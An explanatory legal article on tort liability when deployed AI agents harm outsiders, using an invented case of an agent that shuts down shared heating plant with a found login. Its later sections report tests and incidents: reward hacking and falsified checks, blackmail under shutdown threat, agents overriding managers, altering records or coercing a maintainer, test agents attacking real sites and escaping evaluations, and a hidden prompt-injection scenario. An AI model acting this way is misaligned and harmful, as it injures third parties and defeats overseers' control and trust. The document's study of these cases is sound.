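# Liability when a deployed general-purpose AI model causes harm that nobody intended or predicted

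## The question, and the parts of a tort claim

Tort law lets someone who has suffered harm make the person responsible pay for it. It usually deals with road accidents, botched operations and faulty appliances, but courts can also apply it to new technologies before legislatures have written rules for them. Companies train general-purpose AI models, which legal writers often call "foundation models", on broad data, and people can use them for many tasks. Such a model can injure a stranger while carrying out a harmless instruction, in a way that neither the person who gave the instruction nor the company that made the model intended or predicted. Appellate courts have not yet settled who pays when that happens.

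In an invented example, a property manager wants to cut an office building's heating bill by 15% and gives the job to an AI agent, a general-purpose model set up to plan and take actions with software tools. A small software firm sells the agent as part of a building-management product and pays an AI company to use the underlying model. The agent searches the manager's mailbox for old invoices and finds a heating engineer's login in an email several years old. It uses the login to switch off equipment in the basement over a weekend, which lowers the heating bill. The same equipment heats the clinic next door and cools its medicine store. The medicine spoils, and a patient who receives a dose of it falls ill. The clinic has no heating until engineers restart the equipment, so it closes for a week and loses the income.

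Nobody in the heating case wanted to hurt the clinic. A model malfunctions when it acts harmfully in pursuit of an innocuous task. If the manager had told the agent to sabotage the neighbours, that would have been misuse, and the manager would be the obvious person to sue. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a similar case in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts to do so. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, but they concede that there is little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models.

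### Who controls what

Responsibility in tort tends to follow control, and control over a model depends on how companies make and release it. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Developers produce a modern AI model's function through training, rather than writing it by hand like ordinary software. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) describes the process. The developer starts with a huge number of weights, which are numbers set more or less at random. It feeds in text, much of it from the internet, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of a sentence with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, the model can predict text well but can do nothing else.

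Further training makes the model useful. Annotators supply examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Ordinary software then gives the finished model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and tools that let it act on the world, such as a web browser, a command line or a simulated mouse and keyboard.

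Humans largely cannot understand the model's weights. A court looking for carelessness in the heating case will therefore have to examine the choices that three different parties made around the model, because it will not find a faulty line of code that an engineer should have caught.

The developer is the AI company, which chose the training data and the scoring and decided what to test and how to release the model. Frontier developers mostly release models in closed form, which means customers use the model through a website or a programming interface and never hold the weights. The developer can therefore watch for suspicious use and cut a customer off. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download gives up most of that control.

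The building-software firm is the deployer, the business that builds the model into its own service or operations. (Anthropic, a leading developer, calls such firms "operators".) The firm can write its own system prompt, pay for extra training on its own data, and choose the agent's tools. It also decides whether a person must approve before the agent touches any machinery. The property manager is the user, who set the task, gave the agent access to the mailbox, and could have checked what it was doing. Users differ considerably in how much they can be expected to understand. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, contrasts a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway with the users of an autonomous vehicle, who can hardly judge its risks, and argues that a user's accountability should grow with their capacity to make an informed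 decision.

The agent itself cannot be a defendant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements of the law, assumes in a draft statement on English law that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The draft was open for comment until February 2026. Ramakrishnan makes the same assumption about American law. A 2025 California statute also bars defendants from arguing as a defence that the AI acted autonomously.

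### Negligence, element by element

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The US Congressional Research Service (2019) gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal collision while looking at a phone, and counts four elements in the claim. Law teachers often count five, as in the course outline *Torts notes*, because they split causation into factual cause and scope of liability. The other three are duty, breach and damage. The claimant must normally prove every element separately against each defendant.

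Duty concerns whether the defendant owed the claimant any care. For bodily injury and property damage, the answer is usually yes. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The clinic never bought anything from the AI company and the patient has never heard of it, but neither fact defeats their claims. Under the ordinary rule, all three businesses owed both of them reasonable care if a risk to neighbours was foreseeable.

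The parties would probably dispute breach most. The clinic has to identify something a person or company did, or failed to do, that fell below the standard of reasonable care. The agent's conduct is evidence of such a failure, but the agent itself has no legal duties. Against the AI company, the clinic might argue that nobody tested whether the model, under pressure to meet a target, would use logins it came across. The obvious complaint against the software firm is that it let an agent switch off machinery without a person's approval. The complaint against the manager is that she gave the agent access to years of correspondence and then may not have checked on it all weekend.

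Each of them may have a good answer. The AI company may have run those tests and found no problem. The firm may have blocked the agent from the plant controls, but the agent got in with the engineer's login. The manager may have had no reason to remember the email.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant must normally prove factual cause by showing that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's breach. This means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken care, in which case the agent might still have been in use. If the AI company's fault was failing to run a test, the clinic must show that the test would have exposed the problem and that a repair would have prevented the shutdown. That is hard to show because a model is imperfect even when its makers are diligent. Herbosch points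 out that it may be unclear whether the harm came from substandard development or from the residual error rate of a well-made system.

One remedy Herbosch suggests comes from medical malpractice. When a doctor's carelessness deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award the total loss multiplied by the probability that proper care would have avoided it. Suppose the patient in the heating case has losses of $100,000, and proper testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing the shutdown. She would recover nothing under the ordinary rule, because the breach probably made no difference, but $40,000 under the loss-of-chance rule. Existing law does not apply this rule to AI. The European Union considered but did not adopt a different solution, which would have presumed causation once the victim had shown fault and harm.

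More than one defendant can satisfy the but-for test. The agent could not have reached the plant without the login in the mailbox, and an approval step would also have stopped it. The manager's carelessness and the firm's could therefore both be factual causes of the same loss.

Scope of liability, which American lawyers also call proximate cause, limits a defendant's liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. If the software firm was careless because an unsupervised agent might shut down equipment that other people rely on, the spoiled medicine at the clinic next door is close to the kind of harm that was risked. If the firm's only fault was to let the agent read private correspondence, the relevant risk was a loss of privacy, and the clinic's claim looks much weaker. The result depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues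 observe that nobody yet knows how courts will decide which injuries from AI models were unforeseeable.

Finally, the clinic's two losses are different kinds of damage. The spoiled medicine is property damage, which negligence law readily compensates, as it does the patient's illness. Compensation for the week's lost income is less certain. If the clinic closed because it was cold, and would have closed even if the medicine had not spoiled, the lost income is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. Courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses. Ramakrishnan treats this as a limit on duty, since a defendant has to take care to avoid causing economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The clinic could therefore prove both carelessness and causation and still recover only the price of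 the medicine.

### The other forms of liability

Three other doctrines would let a claimant avoid some of this. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts impose it on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. It is stricter than negligence in some respects and similar in others, and which respects those are varies by state. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, as when an employer is liable for an employee's careless driving.

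None of the three plainly covers the heating case. Courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically don't hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once the object has left its possession. Product liability requires a product, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is one. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone for whom the defendant is legally responsible, and an agent without legal personality cannot commit a wrong in the ordinary sense.

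Negligence has no such threshold requirement. It covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others, including training and releasing a model. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Herbosch also calls negligence the general default, but thinks product liability often suits claims against developers better. Whether negligence is the best rule for AI is a separate question, and Ramakrishnan reports that most scholars who have written on it think it is not.

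### What counts as law

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, case by case. Courts in different states can therefore decide the heating case differently. The sources that lawyers cite about AI liability also differ greatly in legal force, and writing on the subject often fails to distinguish between them.

| Source | Force |
|---|---|
| Statute | Binds the courts of the state that enacted it, or all courts if it is a valid federal law |
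| Decision of a state's highest court | Binds that state's lower courts on its tort law |
| Ruling by a trial court | Decides the dispute in hand; other judges may follow it or not |
| Complaint by a claimant | Allegations only |
| Restatement or Principles of the American Law Institute | Persuasive, until a court or legislature adopts the passage |
| Scholarly article | Persuasive at most |

The upper rows contain little about general-purpose models. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and a settlement sets no precedent. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first suits over a chatbot, got past a motion to dismiss in a federal trial court in Florida in 2025. The companies agreed to settle it in January 2026.

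Courts with little precedent to follow often turn to the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics. Its Restatements set out the common law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. The Institute says it words them as a judge would when announcing the law for a particular case, rather than as a statute (American Law Institute, 2025). It also publishes Principles, addressed mainly to legislatures, agencies and private actors, and to courts where an area is so new that little law exists.

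The American Law Institute chose Principles for AI. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that when the project began, its Reporter (the scholar who leads the drafting), Mark Geistfeld of New York University, said there were too few decisions to restate. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) summarises a later interview in which he described the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The project covers bodily injury and property damage, so it would include the spoiled medicine and the sick patient but not a purely economic loss of income.

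The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is at an early stage. The only formal step recorded on the project's page is the Council's vote in October 2024 to begin. The Institute has called the project's advisers to Philadelphia on October 30, 2026, to discuss a Preliminary Draft. According to the Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a draft states the Institute's position only after both the Council and the members have approved it, and Preliminary Drafts should not be cited. The project may take years to complete. The Institute's Restatement on tort remedies took from 2019 to 2026, according to the blog post *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts"* (2026), and at the same pace the AI Principles would be ready in about 2031.

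The people drafting the Principles are also among the main contributors to the scholarly debate. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan as a Reporter alongside Geistfeld, so if the finished Principles agree with Ramakrishnan's article, they will not independently confirm it. The project's participants also include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as judges, academics and lawyers who represent injured people.

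## What counts as a malfunction when nobody meant the harm

A malfunction is harmful conduct that neither the user nor the developer intended, by a model pursuing an innocuous task. The heating case fits because lowering a heating bill is an innocuous task, and neither the property manager nor the AI company meant the agent to cut off the clinic's heat.

In American tort law, a person intends a result if she acts in order to bring it about or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. A developer may well know that a few of the millions of tasks its customers set will end badly, but courts do not usually treat such statistical knowledge as intention. Similarly, they do not say that a carmaker intends the crashes it can predict.

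Whether a model malfunctioned doesn't depend on whether anyone was careless, so a model can malfunction even when everyone involved took proper care. Calling the shutdown a malfunction describes what happened but doesn't determine whether anyone must pay for it.

### Four things that resemble a malfunction

Misuse involves a person with a wrongful purpose. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the funds. The novice is the wrongdoer, and the model worked as it should. But a model can act the same way in misuse and malfunction. An agent ordered to sabotage the clinic might send the plant the same commands as one that malfunctioned. A court would therefore need to see the agent's instructions as well as a record of its actions.

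A wrong answer is a separate case. Suppose a user asks whether a type of mushroom is edible, the model says yes, and the user eats one and falls ill. The model may have made the answer up or copied it faithfully from a faulty database that the developer attached to it. Either way, it attempted what the user asked for and got it wrong, and the harm came when a person relied on the answer. The heating agent, by contrast, did lower the bill but took a harmful step that nobody had requested. If an agent acts on its own wrong answer, for instance by misreading a plan of the basement and switching off the clinic's boiler, the agent's own action causes the harm and the event is a malfunction.

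The distinction matters partly because American law protects speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for dangerous errors, in part because of First Amendment concerns. This does not mean that developers should escape liability for wrong answers. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that carelessly supplies a bad database should presumptively be liable for the result, even if the model used it sensibly.

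Sometimes whoever modified the model is at fault. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university takes a copy of a developer's model and carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks the university may properly be liable, and he doubts any court would also hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. A natural check is to give the unmodified model the same task. If it makes the same mistake, the modification was probably not the source.

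Finally, a user may knowingly authorise the harm. Suppose the agent proposes the shutdown and warns the manager that the clinic will lose its heating and refrigeration, and she approves it. She still only wants a lower bill, but she knows that harm is substantially certain, so she has intended it. If the agent had only asked for permission to "optimise weekend load", she would have agreed without knowing what that involved, and the shutdown would still be a malfunction.

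### Variations on the heating case

Suppose the manager tells the agent to cut the bill by 15%, "whatever it takes". An employee would take that as a demand for effort, not as permission to use a stranger's password. Unless the manager knew what the agent was likely to do, she did not authorise the shutdown, and it is still a malfunction. Her words could still be evidence of carelessness, because she told the agent to put the target first.

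Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how members of the public in Britain and the United States judge similar cases. Fifty people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the system's causal role at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. In a second experiment, a group of about fifty people who read that the user had told the system to hack the accounts rated the system at 62.2 and the user at 82. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" falls between those two, and the experiments did not test it. The ratings are lay opinion and have no legal force, but juries consist of laypeople, and legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

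In another variation, the manager pastes the engineer's login into her instructions. She has now authorised the agent to enter the control system, but not to switch everything off, so the shutdown is still a malfunction. But the conduct looks less like a crime because the agent used a login that its user had given it, and that weakens one of the arguments the clinic might make.

The agent's plan may also be lawful but reckless. Suppose the software firm gave the agent its own access to the plant, the manager is entitled to run the equipment as she likes, and the agent shuts it down without checking what else it serves. This is still a malfunction, because the definition requires unintended harm but not a crime. "Reckless" normally describes a person who disregards a known risk, so the word is easiest to justify for an agent if it had noted in its log, before the shutdown, that the equipment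 might serve a neighbour.

In the hardest variation, the agent looks up the boiler's manual online, and someone has hidden instructions on the page for any AI agent to shut down the plant. This is misuse because the person who planted the instructions used the model for a wrongful purpose, even though that person is an outsider and the user is innocent. The clinic's claims against the three businesses would still resemble its claims in a malfunction case. It would argue that they should have protected the agent against instructions from strangers. If the page were only an outdated maintenance guide, and the agent followed a line meant for engineers, the shutdown would be a malfunction because nobody would have had a wrongful purpose.

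### How training produces harmful conduct

People state goals incompletely. The manager asked for a 15% lower bill but didn't say that the clinic must stay warm or that other people's logins were off limits, because a human assistant would have known. A model has to learn such limits in training. There, the developer faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it must reduce what it wants to something a computer can score.

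Developers use two main kinds of score in reinforcement learning. For a task with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the score depends on whether the answer is correct. Ramakrishnan attributes most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method. For other tasks, the developer trains a second model on people's judgements of good and bad answers and uses its scores. Both kinds of score are proxies for the developer's aim, and a model can raise its score without achieving that aim.

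Suppose a developer trains agents in a simulated office building and awards one point whenever the simulated meter shows a saving of at least 15%. One attempt adjusts the thermostats, saves 9% and scores nothing. Another shuts down the plant at weekends, saves 16% and scores the point. A third edits the meter's log to show 15% and also scores the point. Training then makes weekend shutdowns and false logs more likely, although a sensible manager would accept only the thermostat changes. The simulation contains no clinic, so harm to the neighbours doesn't affect the score.

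A model that edits the log satisfies the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Shutting down the plant does save energy, but would hurt people if done outside the simulation. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, described both tendencies in a 2026 report that Ramakrishnan quotes. Automated graders can encourage models to exploit the graders' flaws, and scoring by people or other models can reward flattery and manipulation. AI companies told METR that they had seen models get round constraints, falsify checks and take "reckless excessive measures" to complete a difficult task. METR inferred that the training incentives were responsible. Ramakrishnan also finds compelling the theoretical argument that such behaviour may become more common as developers train models on longer tasks, because such training favours strategic planning.

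Nobody at the AI company wrote an instruction to use other people's logins. An engineer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the line and can work out how the corrected program will behave, but no engineer can point to the particular weight in a model that made the agent use the login. The developer can train the model further to make such behavior rarer, but cannot simply delete the behavior.

The heating agent's behavior also differs from an ordinary bug, which usually makes a program depart from what its author was trying to write. The agent may have done just what earned high scores in training, but the people who chose the score did not foresee what it would lead the agent to do.

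### Whether a model can intend anything

Some torts, such as battery and deceit, require intention, while negligence does not. This matters because the intentional torts protect some interests, including avoiding financial loss, that negligence law protects only narrowly. A salesman who lies to a customer to get her money commits deceit. If an AI model used for sales makes the same false statements because of a malfunction, its developer did not intend them, and scholars disagree about whether the model could have intended them.

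Ramakrishnan argues that an AI agent can have an intention in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. If a model hired a hitman, he would have little difficulty describing that as the equivalent of an intentional tort. He has more trouble with the idea of a negligent model, because a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any intelligible process of deliberation that a court could call unreasonable.

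In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the view that AI systems lack intentions and propose that the law apply objective standards to them. An objective standard compares conduct with what would have been reasonable, so nobody has to prove a state of mind. People bear the burden of meeting that standard. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Ayres and Balkin favour a negligence-based approach that holds "designers and users liable for failure to exercise reasonable care".

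This works well for the heating case, where the clinic can argue that giving such an agent access to the plant was careless, whatever the agent's mental state, if it had one. It is less useful to the defrauded customer because her loss is purely economic and therefore hard to recover in negligence. To help her, a court would have to treat the false statements as if someone had intended them.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) objects to describing AI systems as autonomous at all. Kim traces a machine-learning system's output to its input data, algorithms, statistics, software engineering and surroundings, and she prefers to call the resulting harm "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI. She thinks that talk of autonomy may lead legislators to underestimate how far people can reduce the risks, and may lead courts to miss the connection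 between a person's conduct and the system's output. Her examples come from the European Union, where the European Parliament asked the Commission in 2017 to consider a special legal status for robots. Parliament had abandoned the idea by 2020, when it said that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that an AI agent's behaviour is partly random, develops as the user interacts with it and adapts to new contexts, so the human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate. Where that happens, they want the law to stop looking for the origin of an act. In tort, they would use strict or no-fault schemes instead of asking what caused the harm.

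Their argument is more convincing for a research report, where the dispute is over who wrote what, than for the heating case. The clinic does not need to know why the agent opened that particular email, which may be impossible to determine. It can still show that the software firm required no approval for a shutdown and that the manager gave the agent her whole mailbox. Kim's approach therefore suits negligence better, because negligence concerns such choices. She is less convincing when she stresses that the relationship between a system's input and output is known and deterministic. A developer can know how its model computes each output and still be unable to predict the fortieth step of an agent's plan.

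Lay opinion partly supports Kim's worry. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, people assigned the developer a large causal role and the user a smaller one, but their ratings of the AI system did not fall. Jurors who think the same way might blame the AI system itself, even though it cannot be a defendant. Yet when the experimenters swapped the roles of the human and the AI, people consistently rated the human as more causal than the AI for the same act.

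### Two markers of malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a "behavioral malfunction" when a model's conduct is closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime, or when it clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. He wants courts to develop the law so that such conduct can help a claimant prove carelessness. Both criteria are narrower than the general definition of a malfunction, because he wants to single out conduct so plainly wrong that it suggests somebody failed to take care.

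Legislatures already use something like the first marker. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model's conduct, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar test. Both statutes cover developers' safety protocols rather than compensation, but they show that lawmakers can compare a model's conduct with a crime without deciding whether the model has a mind.

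The original heating case has the first marker, since a person who used someone else's login to enter a control system would probably commit a computer crime. The marker is missing when a general-purpose assistant that runs a house malfunctions and the house burns down, because a person who started a fire by accident would not be guilty of arson. The reckless shutdown also lacks the marker, because it was lawful.

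The second marker covers both the fire and the reckless shutdown, because people legitimately expect a household assistant not to burn down the house and a heating tool not to freeze the neighbours. Ramakrishnan would look to the expectations of society as a whole rather than those of customers, which helps the clinic because it never bought the product. But some unlawful conduct endangers nobody. He describes a model that repeatedly enters a stranger's database without damaging it or losing any data, but leaves the owner to spend heavily on investigating the threat. A person who did this could conceivably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, yet it is hard to name the expectation of *safety* that the conduct breaches.

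| Conduct | Analogous to an intentional tort or crime? | Contrary to a clear expectation of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a login it found to shut down the plant | Yes | Yes |
| The agent uses its own access and never checks what the plant serves | No | Yes |
| A household assistant causes a fire | No | Yes |
| A model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it | Probably | Doubtful |
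| A customer-service model makes an offer that the business never approved | No | No |

The last row is also Ramakrishnan's example. A customer relies on the offer and loses money. Ramakrishnan calls this a "contractual malfunction", although it has neither marker, and suggests that tort law might borrow from contract law to deal with it.

Another possible test he mentions is whether the model's behaviour went against the developer's specific intentions for it. Used alone, this would reward a developer for having as few specific intentions as possible, so he also counts intentions a developer would be negligent not to have. Courts could also leave "malfunction" undefined at first and work out its meaning case by case, as American courts largely did with "defect" in the early years of product liability.

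## What tests and incidents show about models that harm others while doing a task

A claimant who alleges carelessness usually has to show what the company knew, or should have known, about how its model might behave. Some of the evidence comes from agents doing ordinary work, but most comes from tests, and testers often switch off safeguards that a customer's version would have. The property manager's agent was a commercial product with its usual safeguards, so reports about agents doing ordinary work would help the clinic most.

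### Agents at ordinary work

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR compiled it for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 and left out any test designed to provoke bad behaviour. It took 24 cases from public documents and believes most of those happened during real use. Another 18 come from METR's own capability tests on models that companies had shared with it, and companies reported the remaining two anonymously.

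METR grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's limits) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The heating agent's use of an engineer's login would probably count as overreach. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

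The catalogue does not show how often such incidents happen, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. METR also chose its own 18 cases for their interest, from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are the reports a developer publishes on a model's testing, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Those two companies may have published more than their rivals. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. It also does not separate incidents involving customers from those involving the developers' own staff, who use these agents heavily. An agent that disobeys its user has not necessarily harmed anyone else.

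The *Frontier Risk Report* covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the work or appear to have completed it. This fits what companies had told METR about models that falsified checks. METR knew of no agent outside an artificial scenario that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The finding about hard tasks matters more to the clinic, because the heating agent's task was only to meet a 15% target.

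*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident outside testing in which the victim was an outsider. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions and tools for personal use, submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library. When the library's maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. If the agent's owner had only asked it to contribute code, this was a malfunction, but if the owner had told it to fight rejections by any means, it was closer to misuse. The harm was to the maintainer's reputation, so he would have a different kind of claim from the clinic's.

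### Simulated workplaces

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. The models worked as agents in fictional scenarios and received information that they faced shutdown or replacement. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that some models blackmailed a person in as many as 96% of test runs. Salib (2025), a legal scholar, stressed in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that these were released models and that essentially all of them would attempt blackmail and corporate espionage, and in some simulations they let a person die.

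No real person was at risk, and the researchers had built the scenarios to force a choice between doing harm and accepting shutdown. The 96% blackmail rate applies to a model facing that choice and is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent blackmails anyone.

Anthropic has reported that its later models have made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures and found several. In one scenario, the agent works for a fictional AI company and objects to an experiment, but its managers decide to run it anyway. In another, a founder closing his company asks the agent to tidy away the record of a payment to himself. A separate model graded the transcripts of 20 runs for each model tested.

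| Model | Runs in which it interfered with the experiment without authority | Runs in which it altered records that could incriminate the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 (11 in secret) | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 (none in secret) | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 (none in secret) | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 (none in secret) | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 (none in secret) | 13 of 20 |
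| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 (none in secret) | 19 of 20 |

Grok 4.3 seldom interfered with the experiment but nearly always altered the founder's records, so no single figure describes how safe a model is. Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. Twenty runs are too few for a ranking, and the researchers had adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, which may have made those models look worse. Sonnet's 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, by their 95% interval.

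The founder's scenario involves misuse, because he wants to mislead his investors. But in some runs GPT-5.5 acted against him. Without being asked, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and, after he had told it to stop acting, warned investors from his laptop. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should have refused to help and done nothing else, because an agent that is wrong about its user's guilt could seriously and irreversibly harm that user.

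*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for the same kind of behaviour, also found large differences between models. Averaged over all conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved 62.1% of the time and Grok 4.20 36.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero in every condition. Yet Sonnet 4.6 openly overrode its managers in 11 of the 20 runs described above. A developer that relied on a good score from one test could be badly wrong about how the model would behave in another situation.

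*AM-Bench* also removed the threat to the model and the opportunity to act on it, and the rates fell to near zero. This helps the defendants in the heating case. Nobody had threatened the agent with shutdown, so a developer could fairly say that the blackmail experiments gave little warning of what the agent did. The clinic would do better to rely on METR's finding about hard tasks, which doesn't depend on a threat to the model.

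### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, acted against people who had no part in the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

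In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but he refused. It also sent harmful files to other people, one of whom suspected the code and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions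 to do so.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also had no real-time monitoring designed for the runs. General security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped everything within about an hour. Nobody had told the agents what they could not do on the internet, although OpenAI (2026) points out that the instructions named the networks they could attack and some systems they could not. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the institute as the attacker. The set-up does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

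AISI used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time entirely in simulation and again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software other people rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks on simulated outside targets.

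Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent's request for approval protects outsiders only if a person reads it. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

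In a test run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, the testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. According to OpenAI, the model mistook the real site for part of the exercise, broke into it, and then used login details it found there to operate it. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data. The cause doesn't lessen the harm to the website's owner, but this is weaker evidence of a malfunction than the AISI runs, because the model did more or less what the testers had asked and their mistake exposed a real site to it.

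Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test also reached an outside company. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that they had escaped from one of its internal evaluations. The agents in the AISI runs, by contrast, never broke out of the sealed test environment and used internet access that the institute had given them. On August 26, METR published an independent investigation of the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

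Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own evaluations, again because a testing environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists this break-in among the incidents that happened during testing. Irregular has also reported related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the environment it used for OpenAI.

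Nearly all of these agents were doing hacking exercises and had permission to attack something. A tester who asks a model to break into a simulated network can expect it to look for ways in, and the failure was that it looked outside the permitted targets, whereas an agent that controls heating isn't asked to break into anything. The incidents are good evidence that a capable agent may ignore the boundary of its task, but weaker evidence about whether an agent doing office work would start hacking.

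### The dispute over the experiments

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at ETH Zurich, argue in *Position* that research of this kind often claims more than it has shown. They are criticising the whole field that describes models' failures in human terms such as deception or self-preservation, not Anthropic's 2025 study in particular. They ask researchers to say whether they are claiming behavioural, functional or causal evidence. Behavioural evidence shows only that a model did something at a certain rate, in a certain setting, according to a certain grader. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect across realistic variations of the setting. Causal evidence shows why the model did it, which requires the researcher to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

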